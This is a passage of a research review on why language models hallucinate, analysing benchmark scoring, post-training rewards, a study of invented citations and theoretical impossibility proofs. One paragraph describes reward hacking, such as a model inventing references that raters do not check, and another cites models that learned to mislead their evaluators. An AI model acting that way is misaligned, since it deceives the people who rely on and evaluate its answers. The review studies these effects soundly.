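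People may also prefer an assistant that answers over one that abstains. WildBench's instructions reflect this view by ranking an unhelpful response below a fair one with mistakes. Kalai and colleagues reply that the value of an answer depends on the situation, and that when users want a guess, a test can still prompt the model to guess by stating openly that wrong answers carry no penalty. They also cite OpenAI's published rules, which rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. However, their experiments measure scores and don't show which assistant people choose. If customers reward confident answers, companies will still have a reason to build models that guess, even after every benchmark has changed.

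Finally, sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves out much, including whether the model expressed doubt. "I would guess 1833" is more honest than "1833", but such a test treats them alike. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and say they kept the three categories for simplicity.

### How scoring had changed by late 2026

Some prominent scores now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks language models, introduced one of them in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is a net score that runs from −100 to 100 and doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. According to the benchmark's web page (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*), Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score at launch, 4.8,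 and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the most accurate models, including GPT-5, tended to guess, which kept them from leading.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer, when it could have declined, among the questions it fails to get right. It isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The model also had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded at the time, 57%. It was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions, and it avoided a wrong answer on only about 6% when it didn't know the right one. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 50%.

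Later results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The company publishes some of the figures below, and the others can be calculated from them.

| Model | Version and date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
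|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | First version, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | First version, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | First version, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1.1, late 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Version 1.1, late 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

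*Figures are approximate, and rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. Fable's accuracy is about 9 points higher than Gemini's, but Fable also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. The ranking reverses in the same way for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which are much weaker models.

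Net scores have risen a lot, but not always because models decline more. Claude Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly in the first version than Claude 4.1 Opus did. It also declined much less often, and it gave wrong answers to a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. In the latest OpenAI result, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the first version with a net score of 44. It wasn't among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which scored 65%, so it was wrong on no more than about 21% of the questions. That is a clear improvement on GPT-5.5.

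The hallucination rate isn't a good measure by itself either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the first version at 1%, meaning it almost never gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. OpenAI similarly notes that a model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

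A general ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now also penalises errors. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the index dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the ten benchmarks in the earlier review, and added AA-Omniscience. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total score in version 5.0.1, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%.

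Even this small weight can make guessing lower a model's score. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 16 wrong, and declines the other 24. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it answered 16 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. It earns 6 points for accuracy and 3 for its hallucination rate. If it guesses on ten of the questions it had declined and gets half of them right, its accuracy rises to 65%. But its hallucination rate rises to 21 out of 35, or 60%, and its total falls from 9 points to 8.5.

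Much of the index still uses the old scoring method. A revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which counts for 10% of the index, gives credit only for right answers. Two sets of computer-based tasks, which count for another 25%, are graded pass or fail.

Developers have also started to report net scores. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Opus 4.6, as a recent example. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes the net score as the main measure of factual hallucination. On an internal set of hard questions, without web search, Mythos Preview was right 60.1% of the time and unsure 12.9% of the time. The other 27% of its answers were wrong, so its net score was about 33. A net score takes off one point for each wrong answer, so it favours answering whenever the answer is more likely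 right than wrong. This is better than rewarding every guess, but too lenient for a question about drug doses.

These changes offer a rough test of the claim that scores shape models, and the results are mixed. Hallucination rates fell across Google's models, as the claim predicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was above 80% in November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 50% in April 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11%, though measured on the newer questions. It is unclear from the figures whether Google was responding to the scores, its customers or something else. GPT-5.5 is a counterexample. OpenAI released it seven months after its own researchers argued that models should stop guessing, when a widely used index was already penalising wrong answers.

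## Do rewards in post-training make models fabricate more?

A reward changes a model directly, whereas a benchmark influences it only when developers act on the score. When researchers reward small models only for correct answers, the models almost stop saying "I don't know". They abstain again when researchers change the reward but keep the same questions. The evidence about rewards based on human preferences is weaker, and a large study of invented citations suggests that much of the fabrication appears before developers apply any reward.

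### Human preferences and automatic checks

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is a second model's prediction of what people will prefer. The reward reflects accuracy only as far as the raters or the reward model can detect it. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model can learn to give high scores to claims it cannot evaluate.

The other kind of reward comes from an automatic check, in which a program or a second language model compares the response with a known correct answer. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train models to reason about maths and code. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and this binary scoring favours guessing over abstaining.

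Both kinds allow reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to assess. For example, a model might raise its score by inventing a reference that raters don't look up. Guessing under an automatic check is less clearly reward hacking, because the developer does want correct answers.

### Do raters prefer confident answers?

People may well prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, especially when they can't tell whether the answer is right. A direct test would be to give raters or a reward model confident and hedged versions of the same answer. None of the training experiments described here included this test, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

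*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which well-calibrated models tended to become overconfident after reinforcement learning, as GPT-4 did in OpenAI's tests. Naboulsi cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators without being trained to. These results fit the idea that raters reward confidence, but they describe the trained models, and training could make a model overconfident for other reasons.

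*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence. It compares several training methods on two openly available chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. In three of the four combinations of model and document access, RLHF changed the average abstention rate by less than 3 percentage points. In the fourth, Llama without documents, abstention rose from 15% to 22%. Rewarding only correctness cut abstention to 2% or less in all four. The effect of RLHF presumably depends on what the raters liked, so these results may not hold for commercial chatbots.

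### Invented citations before and after post-training

Naboulsi's study looks at one kind of fabrication in much more detail. Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model, and wrote 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. Each field has 100 questions of each of these types:

- **Known:** the relevant works exist and are widely cited, so a competent model should be able to name them.
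- **Obscure but real:** the works exist, but have only 2 to 49 citations, so a model is unlikely to remember them.
- **Unanswerable:** the thing in the question doesn't exist, so any citation is an invention.

Naboulsi reasoned that a model limited only by ability would behave similarly on obscure and unanswerable questions, since it can't produce a real citation for either. If rewards were the cause, post-training should increase fabrication most on the obscure questions, where Naboulsi expected the incentive to fabricate to be strongest.

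The models were twelve open-weight checkpoints, saved versions of a model that anyone can download. They included Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, each at four stages: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the final release. Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. Software looked up the citations in bibliographic and legal databases, and a language model with web search judged those the databases didn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

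On the obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. Most of the increase had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Across all question types, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times the base model's after that stage, 17 times after preference training, and 17 times in the final release. Preference training may have increased fabrication further, though these estimates are very uncertain. The last stage, which used verifiable rewards in the Llama models, produced no measurable further increase.

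Base models' rate of false citations is low partly because they rarely cite anything. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final release. An answer without citations can't contain a false one, so some of the rise in false citations comes from models citing more often.

Fabrication rose about as steeply on obscure questions as on known ones, and less steeply on unanswerable ones, so it was not concentrated on obscure questions as predicted. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three more, which raised the chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly opposite to the prediction. This counts against the idea that post-training teaches models to fabricate specifically where a real citation is hard to find. It counts less against a general effect of reward,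 because a model that can't recall an obscure paper may be unable to tell that question from an unanswerable one, and a reward could then raise fabrication on both.

The clearest result came from changing the prompt while leaving the checkpoints alone.

| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

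*Estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation. The changes use unrounded figures.*

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. A prompt can't change what a model has stored, so inability can't be the only cause of the extra fabrication. Longer answers can't be the only cause either. When the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning citations, post-trained checkpoints fabricated in about 45% of answers, 28 points less than when it asked for sources. An earlier version of the analysis, which counted every database match as valid, put this gap at 13 points. Telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation reduced the share of answers containing a citation, across all checkpoints, to 32%, from 68% under the neutral prompt.

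The fall among base models is less reliable than the rise among post-trained ones. One of the three added checkpoints, the Qwen2.5-72B base model, rose from 48% to 72% when asked for citations, much as a post-trained model would, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. With all fifteen checkpoints included, the difference between the two groups shrank to 41.5 points, while the rise among post-trained checkpoints stayed at about 40.

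Naboulsi also built a simple statistical model to imitate a careless rater, using only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It rated the final OLMo 2 release above the base model in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this figure fell to 52%, and nearly all those pairs were ties. Someone who counted sources without checking them would therefore favour the model that fabricates more. But developers don't use this imitation rater as a reward model, so the result shows only that such a preference could arise.

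Instruction-following could also explain the main result. Post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks, and a model that tries to supply two citations when it has learned none will invent them, even if training never rewarded invention. The study can't rule this out because it compares finished checkpoints and doesn't vary the rewards.

Its measurements are rough too. Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to check the automated judge. In a sample of 150, the pipeline caught 78% of the fabricated citations, but 22% of the citations it flagged were real. Partway through the work, the judge also became more likely to flag citations as fabricated, though tests found no sign that this affected some stages of training more than others. The differences between checkpoints are therefore more reliable than the rates.

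### Training the same model with different rewards

To find out whether a reward causes fabrication, researchers can train copies of one model on the same questions with different rewards. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. They compared three rewards:

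- **Binary:** 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.
- **Fixed three-way:** 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the reward that Wei and colleagues proposed.
- **Knowledge-dependent:** the value of an abstention depends on whether the model can currently answer the question.

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No further training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
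| Llama | Binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama | Fixed three-way | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama | Knowledge-dependent | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen | No further training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen | Binary | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen | Fixed three-way | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen | Knowledge-dependent | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

The binary reward ended abstention in both models, but it didn't always increase wrong answers. Llama had rarely abstained, and its accuracy improved so much that it gave fewer wrong answers than before. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions, and once it answered them all, its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63%. Wei and colleagues also found mixed results in Llama. With the binary reward, its average rate of wrong answers rose from 53% to 63% when it worked from memory, but fell from 54% to 48% when it had documents to consult.

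Supervised fine-tuning can also stop a model from abstaining. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama this way on correct answers to the same kind of question, it answered every question and got 60% wrong. This agrees with Naboulsi's finding that most of the rise in invented citations comes with supervised fine-tuning.

The binary and three-way rewards were compared using the same questions and starting model, so the difference in results is good evidence that the choice of reward caused it. A wrong answer in these tests isn't always a fabrication, but the three-way reward removed 79% of Llama's wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. Llama had evidently been making many guesses that it could have withheld.

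### How the training method removes abstentions

Gao and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both use a training method called group relative policy optimization. For each question, the model writes a group of responses. The method compares the reward $r_i$ for each response with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every response in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

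Suppose a model writes eight responses to each of two questions. On the first, one response is right, six are wrong and one is an abstention. On the second, which is harder, seven are wrong and one is an abstention. The table gives each response's reward minus the average for its group of eight, before dividing by the group's standard deviation.

| Reward | One right answer in the group: right / wrong / abstention | No right answer in the group: wrong / abstention |
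|---|---|---|
| Binary | +0.875 / −0.125 / −0.125 | 0 / 0 |
| Fixed three-way | +1.625 / −0.375 / +0.625 | −0.125 / +0.875 |
| Knowledge-dependent | +1.75 / −0.25 / −0.25 | −0.25 / +1.75 |

Under the binary reward, an abstention scores below the group's average if the group contains a right answer, and at the average if it doesn't. Training on thousands of questions can therefore only make abstentions rarer.

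Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same loss after training four models on competition maths. They tested the models on unanswerable questions, many of them maths problems from which a language model had removed essential information. In one problem, somebody erases a number from a set of consecutive whole numbers, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original, the set began with 1. Without that fact the erased number cannot be determined, but a model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

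The training questions came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Even so, after ordinary training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined at most 1% of the unanswerable questions in each of three test sets. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to them. After this training, Llama declined between 70% and 79% of the unanswerable questions in each test set. One set consisted of factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although the training contained only maths. Accuracy on ordinary maths problems usually fell by 5 percentage points or less across the four models, and never by more than 10. A small maths model with 1.5 billion parameters hardly improved at declining unanswerable maths problems.

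This remedy changed the mix of questions but kept the binary reward, so a binary reward doesn't always end abstention. It does when abstaining is never the right response in training. But the experiment mainly tests whether a model can recognize that a problem is missing a number, which is different from recognizing that the model has forgotten a birthday.

### Why a fixed reward for abstaining can silence a model

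If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$, answering pays, as with a penalty in a test, only when the probability $p$ of being right is high enough:

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied $r$ while training two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four possible answers plus "I don't know".

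| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

*Rounded, so rows may not add up to 100%.*

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, abstaining gave the models no advantage, because even a random choice among four answers earns as much on average. With a reward of 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether. Before training, it had got 47% of the questions right without the "I don't know" option, so answering everything would have earned slightly less than zero on average, while always abstaining earned 0.3. Qwen had got 67.5% right, so answering everything would have earned it 0.35, slightly more than always abstaining.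 This probably explains why Qwen only became cautious under the reward that made Granite stop answering.

Before training, Qwen answered 65% of questions correctly and 27% incorrectly when it could abstain. After training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, both figures fell by 17 percentage points. It lost about a quarter of its right answers and more than 60% of its wrong ones, so it was better than chance at choosing what to decline, but it still gave up many right answers. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so each figure could easily be off by 10 points.

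A model can learn to abstain too often even when abstaining earns no positive reward. Gao and colleagues found that the fixed three-way reward, which gives an abstention 0, could also drive Llama into what they call the "abstention trap". In the worked example above, the abstention scored above average even though the model had found the right answer once. With this reward, that happens whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. Early in training, the groups that shaped abstention mostly contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so training pushed the model towards abstaining before it had become better at answering. In runs that updated the model after batches of 64 examples, Llama soon abstained on everything. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

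The trap isn't inevitable. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with documents available and tried three rewards for abstaining. With a reward of −0.5, it abstained on 15% of the test questions and got 27% wrong. With a reward of 0, it abstained on 24% and got 19% wrong, and with 0.5, it abstained on 34% and got 16% wrong. Llama probably avoided the trap partly because the documents helped it find right answers, and each right answer in a group counts against abstaining. Training details also matter. With the fixed three-way reward, Llama abstained on 54% of Natural Questions in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but on only 25% when Wei and colleagues trained it on a different dataset and tested it without documents.

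The opposite problem arises when a model almost never abstains before reward training. On open-ended maths problems, Granite answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on medical questions, with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of the maths problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

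### Rewards that follow what the model knows

The knowledge-dependent reward is meant to avoid both problems. If any response in the group is correct, a correct answer earns 1, and an error or an abstention earns −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 and an error earns −1. This test of whether the model knows the answer uses the model's current responses each time.

The knowledge-dependent reward alone didn't prevent excessive caution. Llama trained with it from the start answered 36% of questions correctly, got 14% wrong and abstained on 50%, close to the result of the fixed three-way reward. Gao and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. In the first, half the questions used the binary reward, which encouraged the model to find answers, and half used the knowledge-dependent reward, which kept it abstaining on some questions. In the second, all the questions used the knowledge-dependent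 reward. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and didn't resume in the second stage.

Wei and colleagues had tried a similar idea without success. Before training, they drew 256 responses to each question to identify the questions beyond the model's knowledge, then rewarded abstention on those. Adding this to the three-way reward slightly worsened Llama's results on the main test. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned, a problem that Gao and colleagues avoid by repeating the check.

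Which reward is better depends on how heavily wrong answers count. With the knowledge-dependent reward, Llama's rate of right answers was 7.8 points higher than with the fixed three-way reward, but its rate of wrong answers was also 5.2 points higher. The knowledge-dependent reward is better if a wrong answer counts against the model as much as a right one counts for it, but the fixed reward, which made Llama more cautious, is better if a wrong answer counts more than 1.5 times as much.

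It isn't clear how well these rewards would work on the long answers in which chatbots often fabricate. Most of the questions in these experiments have short answers that a checker can mark. Gao and colleagues note that three categories work less well for long or open-ended responses, because these can be partly right. The experiments also tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

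Instead of choosing between an answer and silence, a model could give its best answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with a reward that has two parts. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second part is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right. If it states 40%, its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16. If it states 100%, its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. In general, a model that states its true chance $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

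Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward favours both accuracy and calibration if the confidence penalty is suitably bounded, as the Brier score is. With a logarithmic penalty, which is unbounded, the same model would earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence (a reward of 0) than by giving an answer with an accurate 40% confidence (about −0.27 on average).

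They trained on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They also trained a version with the ordinary binary reward.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on those datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
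| Correctness and confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The binary version was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as one would expect from a model that reports near-certainty in every answer. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Instructing the binary version to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

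The model still answers every question, so this reward doesn't by itself reduce the number of falsehoods. The model's confidence in each answer helps a user, or a program that filters responses, decide which ones to distrust. That confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where the calibration error remained 0.21 and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

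## Could a lack of ability explain fabrication instead?

Changing a reward can make a model abstain more often, but it doesn't explain why the model lacked the right answer. If a lack of ability explains fabrication, that question is more basic, because a model that could reliably store, retrieve, represent and check facts would rarely have to guess.

### Errors that better incentives would not fix

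Kalai and colleagues accept part of this explanation. They say a model can be poor for two reasons. The family of models it belongs to may be unable to represent a concept, just as a straight line cannot separate the points inside a circle from those outside it. Or the family may be able to represent the concept, but training has produced a model that fits badly.

Their example of an incapable family is the trigram model, a common design in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability, $q$, after each. If the two prompts are equally common and these are the only possible endings, its error rate is

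$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}q = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $q$.

Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general result, Theorem 4. Let $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ be the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the family $\mathcal{G}$ can reach when it labels responses as valid or as errors. If every question has exactly one right answer among at least $C$ choices, and the model can't abstain, then

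$$\text{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

A trigram model gives "her mind" the same label after both prompts, and that label is right for only one of them. The same is true of "his mind", so $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ is 1/2. With $C = 2$, the bound is also 1/2. No reward or penalty could lower this error rate as long as the model has to choose an ending. Current models don't make this mistake because they use more of the preceding text.

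Counting letters is a more recent example. In May 2025 tests described in the OpenAI preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, and some answers were as high as 6 and 7. These models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters, which explains why DeepSeek-V3 failed to find the right answer. But the prompt told the models to give the number only if they knew it, so something other than this inability has to explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave a wrong number all ten times.

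Invented citations, which the argument from singletons doesn't predict, are harder to classify. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may simply be a less reliable store of titles than a database built from the same text. The preprint's authors asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which he completed in 2001:

| Model | Title it gave | University and year it gave |
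|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |

No model got the title or the year right, but all three titles would suit a computer scientist who works on machine learning. A network that had stored the gist of a person's work but not the details might give such answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest poor storage as a possible cause but don't test it. It can't be the whole cause, because Naboulsi's post-trained models invented far more citations when a prompt asked for sources.

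### The argument that transformers can't recognize their own ignorance

Ackermann and Emanuilov think that inability is the whole cause. Their argument in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) starts from the claim that a transformer produces each token from the ones before it, and that nothing in its design lets it "suspend, defer, or decline".

A language model places "Socrates" near "Plato" and "Athens" because the words often occur together and not, Ackermann and Emanuilov argue, because it represents the people or the city. A likely continuation is usually true where the training text is dense, but where the text is sparse, the model has only a weak signal and fills the gap with details that fit the pattern. Ackermann and Emanuilov call these sparse areas "ontological boundary conditions" and expect invented biographies and references there. They argue that the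 model can't distinguish a weak signal from a missing fact, so rewarding abstention gives it no basis for deciding when to abstain.

A transformer has to produce tokens, but Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that it can learn to produce "I don't know". Their argument therefore depends on whether it can learn when to produce it. A rough cue might be enough, such as how rare a name is. If a name hardly ever appeared in the training text, the model probably learned little about that person. A model that abstained on rare names would often be right to do so, even if it had no concept of ignorance.

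Their evidence comes from earlier experiments. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) wrote 17,726 questions about American rivers, using facts from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They stored the facts as 118,047 statements, each linking a subject to a property or to another thing. The "Licensing Oracle" checks every claim in a model's answer against these statements and against rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If any claim fails, the system replies "I don't know".

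| System | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3-4B, fine-tuned on the answers | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with retrieved documents | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Retrieval from the store of facts, with the Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

With the Oracle, the system gave no false answers to questions the store couldn't support, and it abstained only when appropriate. A second test of 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another gave nearly the same results.

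This success follows almost directly from the design, because the system blocks every claim missing from a database and the evaluation used the same database to judge which answers were correct. A language model had also filled in about 15% of the attributes in the river data, so some of the entries treated as facts may be fabricated. The evaluation assumed that the software extracted every claim perfectly, and Ackermann and Emanuilov ran each condition only once.

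More importantly, none of the experiments varied a reward or a scoring rule. A filter blocks falsehoods equally well whatever caused them, so its success doesn't show what the cause was. That success also fits Kalai and colleagues' account, since they agree that a system restricted to a database could avoid hallucination.

The closest thing to a test of incentives is the Gemma model fine-tuned to abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov replaced its incorrect answers in the training data with "I don't know". Afterwards, 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate, which they describe as close to the 50% expected by chance. But the rate expected by chance is the share of questions on which abstaining is appropriate, which they don't report. If that share were 80%, a model that abstained at random would be right 80% of the time. They also count an abstention as appropriate only if the database doesn't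 support the claim, so a model that sensibly declined a question because it had never learned the answer would be marked wrong whenever the database contained it.

The fine-tuning also seems to have gone wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov trained Gemma on the entire dataset and tested it on nearly all the same questions, yet the version trained on the answers got only 8.5% right, below the 20% they give for random guessing. The experiments are therefore not good evidence that a better-trained model couldn't learn when to abstain.

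### Proofs that every model must fail somewhere

A different argument for inability applies to any computer program. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the output of a "ground truth" function, which is correct for every input. They prove that no model can match every ground truth function that a computer could calculate. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a version of the proof that uses diagonalization.

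List all the models in one order and all the questions in another. Then define the truth so that each model is wrong about the question with its own number. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it could look like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth, by construction | no | yes | no |

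The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal, so no model matches all of it. The same method works for an infinite list of models. Training a model further or making it bigger only turns it into another model on the list.

However, the proof defines the correct answers based on the models' answers. It shows that some set of facts would make each model wrong, but not that the real world contains those facts. Real facts, such as people's birthdays, don't depend on what a model answers. The proof also guarantees only one error per model, which might be on a question that no one would ever ask.

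Mohsin and colleagues offer a second theorem, that each model can be made to fail infinitely often. The printed proof doesn't establish this. It uses question $k$ to make the model numbered $k \bmod (k+1)$ fail, but that number is always $k$, so each model is guaranteed to fail only once. The theorem is true, and the proof works if it instead uses successive questions against models in the order $0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, where every model appears infinitely often.

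Their third theorem concerns a real problem, predicting whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose a language model always answered "stops" or "runs forever" and made only a finite number of mistakes. Someone could list the corrections, and the model and the list together would answer correctly in every case. Since that is impossible, a model that always answers must make infinitely many mistakes.

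But this theorem allows only two answers. If "I don't know" were also allowed, a model could run each program for a million steps, answer "stops" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise abstain. It would never be wrong. Mohsin and colleagues describe the choice as one between an incomplete answer and a hallucination. The diagonal proof counts an abstention as a failure because it doesn't match the assigned truth. These proofs establish that no model can answer every question correctly, which is weaker than saying that every model must state falsehoods.

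This reply leaves the practical problem unsolved, because a model that always abstains is useless. The OpenAI preprint cites work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. The theorems can't establish how many useful answers a chatbot would have to give up to avoid errors, or whether it can tell which questions to decline.

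Mohsin and colleagues also point to limited capacity. There are only about $2^c$ programs of $c$ bits, far fewer than the number of possible sets of facts, so a model of fixed size can't reproduce most of them exactly. Dates and other arbitrary details are especially hard to compress. But a birthday takes only about 8.5 bits ($\log_2 365$), so a billion birthdays would fit in roughly a gigabyte, not counting the names. Networks don't store facts this compactly, but DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion parameters, so a shortage of space is probably not why it got Adam Kalai's birthday wrong.

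### Signs that models register what they know

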